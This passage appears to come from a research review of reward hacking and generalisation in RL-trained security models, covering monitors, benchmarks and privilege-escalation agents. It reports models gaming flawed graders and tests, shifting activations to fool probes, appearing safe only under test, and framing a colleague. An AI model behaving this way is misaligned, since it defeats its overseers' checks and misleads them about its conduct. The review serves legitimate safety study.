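In some of the failed runs, the model kept hacking but changed its answers in ways that made the monitor less accurate. *Steering RL Training* found signs of this in a few runs, and Wong and colleagues found clearer evidence. When the monitor was a judge, features that made hacks look more legitimate became more common. When it was a probe, the model first exploited mistakes the probe already made, and later its internal activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores.

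A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would work during training. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right only 70% of the time but made its mistakes at random. It did at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy, because random mistakes follow no pattern that a model could learn. Real detectors make systematic mistakes. If the trained detector in SecCoderX consistently misses one kind of vulnerable code, for example, a model could learn to write more of it.

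Evasion can also carry over to other judges. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. This adds to the doubt about the OpenVul study, whose two judges agreed but could share a weakness. However, OpenVul's judges see reference material about the real flaw, which should make them harder to mislead.

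Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. At the strongest probe setting, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues had more success when they combined several changes, including easier problems, more sensitive monitors and stronger judges. In a test that rewarded a model for adding facts to biographies, even false ones, the improved judge fully suppressed the invented facts, but the improved probe barely helped.

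### Why other small models rarely learned to hack

The research group EleutherAI struggled to get small models to learn reward hacking. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The easiest only requires a particular string in a comment, while a harder one alters the data that the grader uses to compute the right answers. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader provides the true score. Although the prompts contain hints from which a model could work out the flaw, Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned hacking very slowly or not at all during reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked for it.

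EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

EleutherAI dropped Qwen3-4B from further study because it missed many types of exploit and often wrote honest code that failed on unusual inputs. Yet the same model learned to hack in every unmonitored run on the LeetCode problems. These results are compatible because a small model can be too weak to find many different loopholes but still learn to repeat one that it finds by accident. On the LeetCode problems, the model needed only one trick, which worked on all 992 training problems, and the prompt named the function to replace. EleutherAI's collection has an average of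 about 29 problems per exploit type, so a hack found by luck is useless on most other problems unless the model generalises from it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which trick a model will learn first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with judges that sometimes accept meaningless answers, such as a single bracket. They calculated each trick's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step. If the starting model uses a trick in 2% of the 256 answers in a step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1.

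Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks through fine-tuning, because the original model used them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Runs without the planted tricks showed no hacking within 300 steps. With the tricks planted, hacking took off only on hard problems. The trick with the highest exposure took off first in all 12 of the main runs where hacking took off, while the trick that the judge accepted most often did so in only six.

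No trick with an exposure below 1.92 became common in the main runs. The LeetCode hack started below 0.23 and still became dominant, so the threshold doesn't apply across different models and training settings. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SimHack* from 325 runs on LeetCode problems. A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer before half its answers were hacks. The timing also varied between runs with identical settings. Exposure therefore seems more useful for comparing tricks within one training setup than for predicting when hacking will begin in another.

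Earlier training can matter as much as the reward. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on Countdown-Code, and only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because the researchers had kept every solution that passed the flawed test. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90%, while Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B kept its hacking near zero and gave the highest true score of any remedy in the study.

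### Whether a learned shortcut spreads

The Countdown-Code models also hacked on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. In the number game they mostly learned to change the test, while on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers to visible tests directly into their code. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 4% before training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the increase could come from a loss of ordinary skill, because the share also rises if a model writes fewer solutions that pass without hacking.

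*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) provides further evidence that reward hacking can spread to tasks outside training. It tests a method that confines unwanted behaviour to a removable part of the model. Before that part was removed, a Qwen3-8B model trained on a version of Countdown-Code hacked 39.6% of the time on LeetCode problems, compared with 11.5% for the original model. On those problems, it used a kind of hack it had not seen in training. On HumanEval, the rate rose from 1.4% to 8.7%, but the standard deviation was 7.7 points across eight runs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

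*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tested four kinds of loophole. Models learned to appear safe only in what looked like tests, to claim that wrong answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to change a score field directly. These behaviors spread to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". They also passed from a teacher model to its students through supervised fine-tuning, and in several cases they were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning. A model's ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as it exploited a loophole more often, so a rising task score doesn't rule out reward hacking.

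More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on code may also start to behave badly in other ways. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in models trained in the company's own production environments. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They planted three ways to cheat on competitive programming problems. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks.

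Models learned to hack the reward in most settings, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. When the prompt described the hacks, the most affected models scored about 4 to 6% on a combined measure of misbehaviour. One 7-billion-parameter model from the document version scored 12.8%, mainly because it framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one test. In a second run, the same model did so in 39% of cases.

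Hacking may not be the only cause of this misbehaviour. Two of the larger models misbehaved more after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. A comparison model, trained the same way but without working loopholes, also came to misbehave slightly more. Golechha and colleagues suggest that with only three hacks, a model may memorise each one instead of learning to cheat in general.

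### What carries over to security rewards

The LeetCode model had to find a rare trick by chance before GRPO could amplify it. A model that repairs vulnerabilities may often produce bad patches from the start, as in the earlier example where three of eight attempts were crash guards. Researchers could estimate the risk before training, much as Lyu and colleagues do, by sampling patches from the starting model and measuring how many pass the quick check but fail a stricter one. A high rate would be a reason to improve the quick check before training.

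Countdown-Code also suggests that the stricter check is worth using to filter the SFT data. Filtering requires only one run per example, whereas GRPO needs a score for every new attempt. It is uncertain how much this would help with security patches. Rajan's audit classified 6.9% of one set of accepted code repairs as wrong, compared with 1.2% hacks in the Countdown-Code data, but those repairs contained many different mistakes. A model may not learn a single habit from them as readily as it would from repeated examples of the same trick.

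Penalties for hacking are harder to transfer to security tasks. Every hack in Countdown-Code changes the test, the given numbers or the target, which the model should have left alone, so a simple file comparison can detect it. An incomplete security patch may change the same lines as a good one, so a monitor would have to find the attack that still works, which the original check failed to do.

These experiments did not test whether a model that learns to replace its tests would also write more crash guards, or whether training on weak patch checks makes a model more likely to cheat on ordinary code. Nor did they test the remedies on security rewards. Researchers could start by rewarding a small model for stopping one known attack on each vulnerability, while leaving several other working attacks out of the reward. If the share of accepted patches that fail against these hidden attacks rose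 in most of ten runs, that would be good evidence that the reward taught the model to write incomplete fixes.

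## Tests on exploits and vulnerabilities not seen in training

If a patch blocks new attacks on a vulnerability from the training set, that is evidence that the patch works, but not that the model can handle other vulnerabilities. Testing that requires cases the model did not train on. Researchers describe such cases as "held-out" or "unseen" whether they change only the password in a familiar exercise or involve a different kind of flaw, which is a much harder test.

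### How far a test lies from the training data

The table orders tests roughly from nearest to farthest.

| New in the test | What success supports | How a model could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a known exercise, such as a password | The model did not memorise exact answers | It repeats a fixed procedure for each exercise |
| Exercise of a known type | It recognises the type in another setting | The exercise is a near copy of one in training |
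| Later date | Its skill carries over to newer code | Pre-training included the newer fix |
| Project | It doesn't rely on one project's names and habits | The two projects share copied code |
| Vulnerability type | It can work out an unfamiliar mechanism | The base model already knew the type |
| Language or task | It learned something general about investigating software | Training only fixed its output format or tool use |

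The order is approximate, because a buffer overflow in a new project may look just like those in training, and the next release of a familiar project may contain a vulnerability unlike any in training. Many tests also combine several changes or make one only partially. For example, OpenVul's test functions come from later commits than its training functions but may belong to the same projects.

### How leakage can imitate transfer

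A model's pre-training data covers a large part of the public web, so it may include the test. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) published the Linux benchmark in *LLMs as Hackers*, and Normann and colleagues later used it to test their 4-billion-parameter model. The base model, a version of Qwen3-4B, dates from 2025, so its pre-training data could include descriptions of the benchmark's scenarios and their solutions.

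Published solutions can help models a great deal with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player proves success by finding a hidden piece of text called the flag. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 658 challenges and found public write-ups for 150 of them. They removed the flags from the write-ups and added the rest to the prompt. On average, models then solved 217 challenges instead of 168. If all the extra solves were on challenges with write-ups, they amount to about a third of those challenges. A write-up partly memorized in pre-training would help less than one in the prompt, but the effect could still be large.

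Comparing a model's scores before and after training only partly corrects for memorized solutions. Suppose a model remembers the solutions to 60 of 100 test challenges but solves only 10 because it usually calls its tools incorrectly. Training that only fixes the tool calls could raise its score to 60, even though the model still couldn't solve a challenge it had never read about.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. When Li and colleagues merged two datasets for *VULPO*, they removed duplicate samples so that none appeared in both the training and test sets. This is necessary, but an exact comparison misses a function that a second project copied and renamed, or a fix that developers applied slightly differently in two versions of a program.

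Researchers can also leak information from a test by using it to choose among models. If they save ten versions during training and report the one with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck. To avoid this, they need to choose the version using a separate set of cases.

### PrivEsc-LLM: familiar methods on new machines

Normann and colleagues guarded against the last two kinds of leakage unusually well. To train their privilege-escalation model, PrivEsc-LLM, they generated machines from ten families of known misconfiguration and randomized the details. The families included a reusable password left in a file, a weak root password, and a script that any user can edit and that root runs on a schedule.

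The test used 12 fixed scenarios from the public benchmark. Normann and colleagues kept the passwords, file names and programs in those scenarios out of the generators. They also withheld one whole family, which involves Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers. They chose the training data, reward and final checkpoint using other generated machines, not the benchmark.

These measures can't undo exposure during pre-training. An earlier version of *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) said that its set-up "prevents data leakage". The current version says that it "mitigates" leakage, which is more accurate.

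Each model attempted every scenario ten times, with at most 20 rounds counted in the main score:

| Model | Successful runs out of 120 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 49 | 40.8 |
| After SFT | 95 | 79.2 |
| PrivEsc-LLM, after SFT and reinforcement learning | 112 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100 |

The earlier version gave 95.8% for PrivEsc-LLM and 97.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap to the best model now looks larger.

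Of the 63 additional successes, 46 came from SFT and 17 from reinforcement learning. Six of those 17 were in a scenario with a multi-step attack on a scheduled job, five in the scenario with a weak root password, two in the Docker scenario, and four across the other nine scenarios. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly made the model more reliable at methods it had already learned by imitation.

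Normann and colleagues explain that the SFT model ran out of rounds in the two scenarios where reinforcement learning brought the most improvement. It tried too few passwords in one and didn't finish the attack in the other. More rounds alone would probably not have fixed this. When they later reran the benchmark with 240 attempts per model, extending the limit from 20 rounds to 60 raised the SFT model's success rate only from 80.8% to 82.5%. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed what the model tried as well as its speed.

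The same reruns suggest a somewhat smaller benefit from reinforcement learning. With the original prompt, PrivEsc-LLM scored 90.0%, which was 9.2 points above the SFT model, down from 14.2 points in the main test. With two other prompts, the gaps were 15.4 and 12.5 points. Training also made the model much less sensitive to wording. When the prompt contained only the task and its basic rules, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, while PrivEsc-LLM's fell from 90.0% to 88.3%.

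Model size can't explain the improvement, because Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times as large, reached only 51.7% without this training. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) cites earlier success rates of 8 to 16% for small open models on standard privilege-escalation tasks. The paper found that prompting techniques helped, especially those that make the model reflect on its progress, and that local models had more trouble finding a weakness than exploiting it.

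### The one withheld family

The overall score matters less than how much the benchmark differs from the training machines. Ten of the 12 scenarios belong to families in the training set, with different details, and PrivEsc-LLM solved all ten in every run of the main test. An eleventh has no direct counterpart in training, but the base model already solved it. Only the Docker scenario tests an unfamiliar method that the base model had not mastered.

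In the Docker scenario, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in two of ten runs, and the SFT model in none. All eight of PrivEsc-LLM's failures in the main test occurred in this scenario. It detected its Docker access each time and usually gained full control inside a container, but it rarely got from there to the host machine. The model found the weakness but usually couldn't exploit it, which is the reverse of the difficulty Probst and colleagues describe.

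The 93.3% therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. On a benchmark with six familiar and six withheld families, success rates of 100% and 20% would average 60%. Running a scenario ten times shows how reliably the model solves it, but adds no information about other scenarios. The study has only one case that tests transfer to a new vulnerability type.

The Docker case may also reflect the base model more than the training. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model, solved the Docker scenario in all ten runs without this training. Normann and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B lacks knowledge about Docker, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model already has. Withholding a family that the base model sometimes solves would be a fairer test of whether practice on one kind of attack helps with another.

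A fixed checklist could explain much of the success on familiar families. A model that has practised ten methods can look for signs of each and apply the one that fits. Human testers use checklists too, and they are useful on a machine with a known kind of misconfiguration. A checklist would also explain why PrivEsc-LLM succeeded within five rounds in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude, which had no training on these families and needed more rounds to explore.

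Longer training reduced success on new machines, even those from familiar families. After 300 steps, the model with the selected reward solved 90% of a separate set of generated machines, compared with 76% before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps it solved 87%, although success on the training machines stayed high. With a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, success fell from 90% to 75%. Normann and colleagues think this bonus taught the model to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. Part of each decline is probably chance, because they picked the best of ten checkpoints and tested each with only 100 runs. But the 15-point fall is large enough to suggest overfitting.

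The benchmark also has no secure machines, so a model never has to conclude that it can't find a way in. In an actual security test, a model that wastes hours on a well-configured server or reports weaknesses that aren't there would be much less useful than its benchmark score suggests.

### Random-Crypto: knowledge or steadier tool use

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used their own dataset of generated exercises, Random-Crypto. It covers 50 families of cryptography challenges, from simple letter substitution to faulty digital signatures. For each challenge, software picks new keys, encrypts a random flag and adds a short story. The dataset has 5,000 challenges for training and 50 hand-checked ones for testing.

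Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO for about 250 steps and did no SFT of their own. The model could run Python code up to four times per attempt. Finding the flag earned 1 point, but the model could also earn up to 0.8 without it: 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. On hard challenges the model settled into collecting only these smaller rewards, so they trained it only on easy ones and added penalties for inventing a flag or a tool's output.

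After training without hints, the model solved 88% of test challenges at least once in eight attempts. The size of the improvement is unclear because Muzsai and colleagues give the starting value as 35% in one place and 10% in another. The 10% comes from the full test set, but they describe the results after training as covering its easy subset. The 35% is more plausible for easy challenges. Individual attempts succeeded about 10% of the time when training began, so if the model could solve only 10% of the challenges at all, it would have had to solve those on every attempt. But before training, it solved only 2% of the test set in at least five of eight attempts. A rise from 35% to 88% would still be a large gain.

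These test challenges are close to the training data. A Caesar cipher, for instance, shifts each letter by a fixed number of places and has only 25 possible shifts. If training drew evenly from the easy families, the model would have practised on most of the shifts. The trained model was also inconsistent, solving only 24% of the challenges in at least five of eight attempts.

Much of the early progress came from running code successfully and formatting answers correctly. At first, the model often wrote a suitable program and then made up an answer before the program ran. The share of attempts with code that ran successfully rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and the share of answers in the right format rose from 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50. The success rate climbed gradually from 10% to 30% over the whole of training, so formatting can't account for all of the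 improvement. The later gains could come from a better understanding of cryptography or from more reliable scripts for the same ciphers.

Muzsai and colleagues attribute the gains to improved tool use and procedural reasoning, but they didn't run an experiment that separates these from knowledge. A simple test would be to change the software so that it ignores any answer given before the code has run, then retest the untrained model. Any improvement would show how much of the gain came from learning to wait for the code to run before answering.

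### Random-Crypto outside cryptography

The outside tests also suggest that training improved the model's habits more than its knowledge. The first, picoCTF, has 120 challenges in six categories, including cryptography. Two versions of the model, both given hints during at least part of their training, each solved 18% of the challenges at least once in eight attempts. The untrained model solved 7% according to the results table and 10% according to the text. Muzsai and colleagues don't break the gain down by category, so it may come largely from the cryptography challenges.

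The version trained entirely without hints solved only 8%, although it was the most consistent on Random-Crypto. Choosing a model by its consistency on Random-Crypto would therefore have selected the one that transferred least. Each version apparently had only one training run, so another run might rank them differently.

The second outside test was a set of 135 multiple-choice cryptography questions. The model trained first with hints and then without them answered 19% correctly at least once in eight attempts, compared with about 4% for the untrained model. Muzsai and colleagues see this as transfer to a new format. But the questions have four to eight options, and if each has one right answer, random guessing would succeed at least once in eight attempts on 66% to 90% of them. Both models did far worse than chance, presumably because they rarely gave an answer in an acceptable form. The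 increase is therefore much better evidence that the model learned to format its answers than that it learned more about cryptography.

### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Zhuo and colleagues used imitation alone to train models whose skills transferred to other competitions. Two large open models attempted the CTF-Dojo challenges, whose ports and file paths were randomised to discourage solutions that depended on them. The researchers kept 486 successful attempts on 274 challenges and used them to fine-tune Qwen3 models. They then tested the models on 323 challenges from three outside benchmarks.

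The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 13.3% to 18.9%, and the 14-billion-parameter model from 20.1% to 25.7%. Most of the smaller model's gain came from challenges for high-school students, where it rose from 41.8% to 53.8%. It rose from 1.6% to 4.2% on university-level challenges and from 5% to 10% on professional ones, equivalent to two more professional challenges out of 40.

The university-level benchmark may be less independent of the training data than it looks. Its challenges come from CSAW, a student competition, from 2017 to 2023. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that overlapped with their test sets, but the published training list still includes others from CSAW in 2017, 2020 and 2021. These are not necessarily duplicates, but they may share authors, tools and favourite tricks with the test challenges.

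The best Random-Crypto models gained about 11 points on picoCTF, and the 8-billion-parameter CTF-Dojo model gained 12 on a benchmark that also comes from picoCTF. The similarity means little because Muzsai and colleagues (Random-Crypto) counted success in any of eight attempts, Zhuo and colleagues (CTF-Dojo) measured the success rate of single attempts, and the two teams started from different models.

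Zhuo and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a next step, but starting with it would be difficult. In their tests, Qwen3-14B solved only 12.9% of the training challenges without hints. On most of the others, GRPO would initially have no successful attempts to reinforce, whereas imitation can use solutions that a larger model found.

Imitation may also generalize to new vulnerability types. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter detector on the reasoning of two larger models, discarding analyses that reached wrong answers. They report that the detector, trained on Python, C and C++ code, also works on Java and on CWE types absent from training. They avoided reinforcement learning partly because of the computing it requires and partly because they expected a reward for correct verdicts to be unstable and easy to hack. OpenVul later collapsed under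 a reward of this kind, based on CWE types, which supports that concern.

Nie and colleagues also connected the detector to CodeQL, which retrieved related code for each function, and reported 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five maintained projects. These discoveries are valuable evidence of what the combined system can find, because no public description of the flaws existed for the model to reproduce. They don't show how much the training contributed, which would require running the untrained model in the same system.

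*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) directly compares a general security model after SFT with the same model after further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 5.8 points on a test of matching vulnerabilities to CWE types and 9.7 points on a test of identifying attack techniques in reports. The training data included cybersecurity, mathematics and instruction-following. Scores on two general question-answering benchmarks rose by 36.1 and 45.1 points. Gains that large suggest that the SFT model often failed to use the supplied text or to answer in the expected form, and that reinforcement learning corrected this. They don't show that the model can find new kinds of vulnerability.

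*Pentest-R1* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with two stages of reinforcement learning. The model solved eight of the 33 tasks in AutoPenBench (24.2%), one more than GPT-4o (21.2%). On Cybench, a set of 40 professional CTF challenges, it scored 15.0%, which the paper describes as equal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, Zhuo and colleagues measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30.0% on Cybench with different supporting software, so matching a larger model in one set-up is weak evidence that the small model has the same ability.

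To measure what reinforcement learning adds, researchers could continue training two copies of the same SFT model with equal compute, one through more imitation and the other through reinforcement learning. Testing both on several vulnerability types withheld from training would show whether reinforcement learning teaches more transferable skills or only makes familiar ones more reliable.

### From smart contracts to other software

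*Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the security company depthfirst, covers a much larger shift between training and testing. The company trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is far larger than the other models here, to find vulnerabilities in smart contracts, then tested it on an internal benchmark of known vulnerabilities in other kinds of software. The post reports that success rates in one attempt and in three attempts both improved "considerably" over the original model, but gives no figures.

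The test differed from training in several ways. The benchmark covers various programming languages and vulnerability types, and the model worked with new tools and prompts. depthfirst argues that the training and test tasks both involve following untrusted data through a system and finding where a check is missing. This is a reasonable explanation, since a missing permission check can matter as much in a contract that holds money as in a web application.

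A less impressive explanation is that the model learned to report more vulnerabilities. depthfirst acknowledges that the number of reports grew steadily with training, and that trying to find every flaw increases false alarms. Its main public test, EVMBench Detect, doesn't penalise false alarms. If each report had an independent 5% chance of naming the real flaw, five reports would find it 23% of the time and fifteen would find it 54% of the time, with no improvement in the model's judgment.

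This favourable result comes from a company testing its own model on a private benchmark, and the post doesn't say whether the benchmark penalises false alarms. If it doesn't, part of the apparent transfer could come from the model learning to list more suspected flaws in general. Publishing the number of reports per task before and after training would help settle this, as would testing the model on repaired versions of the same programs.

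### Distances tested so far

The following table omits Team Atlanta's 18 cases and Vul-R2's gain on SVEN, because the test cases in both studies may overlap with the training data. The baseline is the same model after SFT where that figure exists, to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The largest gap in the evidence is on new vulnerability types. None of the detection or repair studies here withheld several whole types from training and reported results before and after reinforcement learning. In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues claim strong generalisation to vulnerabilities outside the training distribution, but a vulnerability can be new to a model and still belong to a type it saw in training. The only small-model result on a new programming language comes from imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning.

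| New in the test | Study and model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Normann and colleagues, 4B | Same model after SFT | About 85% to 100% on ten familiar scenarios |
| Parameters | Muzsai and colleagues, 8B | Untrained model | 10% or 35% to 88%, in eight attempts |
| Exercise | Zhuo and colleagues, 8B, imitation only | Untrained model | 13.3% to 18.9% |
| Exercise | *Pentest-R1*, 8B | GPT-4o | 24.2% against GPT-4o's 21.2% on AutoPenBench |
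| Later date | OpenVul, 4B | Same model after SFT | 15.0% to 21.1% of pairs correct |
| Project | VulAgentRL, 7B | Same model after SFT | 26.4% to 37.8% of pairs correct |
| Project | SeCuRepair, 7B | Same model after SFT | Similarity to the developer's patch up from 25.9% to 31.3% |
| Vulnerability type, in attack | Normann and colleagues, 4B | Same model after SFT | 0 of 10 runs to 2 of 10, in one scenario |
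| Vulnerability type, in detection | Nie and colleagues, 7B, imitation only | Untrained model | Reported transfer to unseen CWE types |
| Vulnerability type, in repair | None | – | Untested |
| Language | Nie and colleagues, 7B, imitation only | Untrained model | Reported transfer to Java |
| Language, with reinforcement learning of a small model | None | – | Untested |
| Task | Muzsai and colleagues, 8B | Untrained model | 7% or 10% to 18% on picoCTF, in eight attempts |
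| Type, language and tools together | depthfirst, 120B | Untrained model | Reported improvement, without figures |
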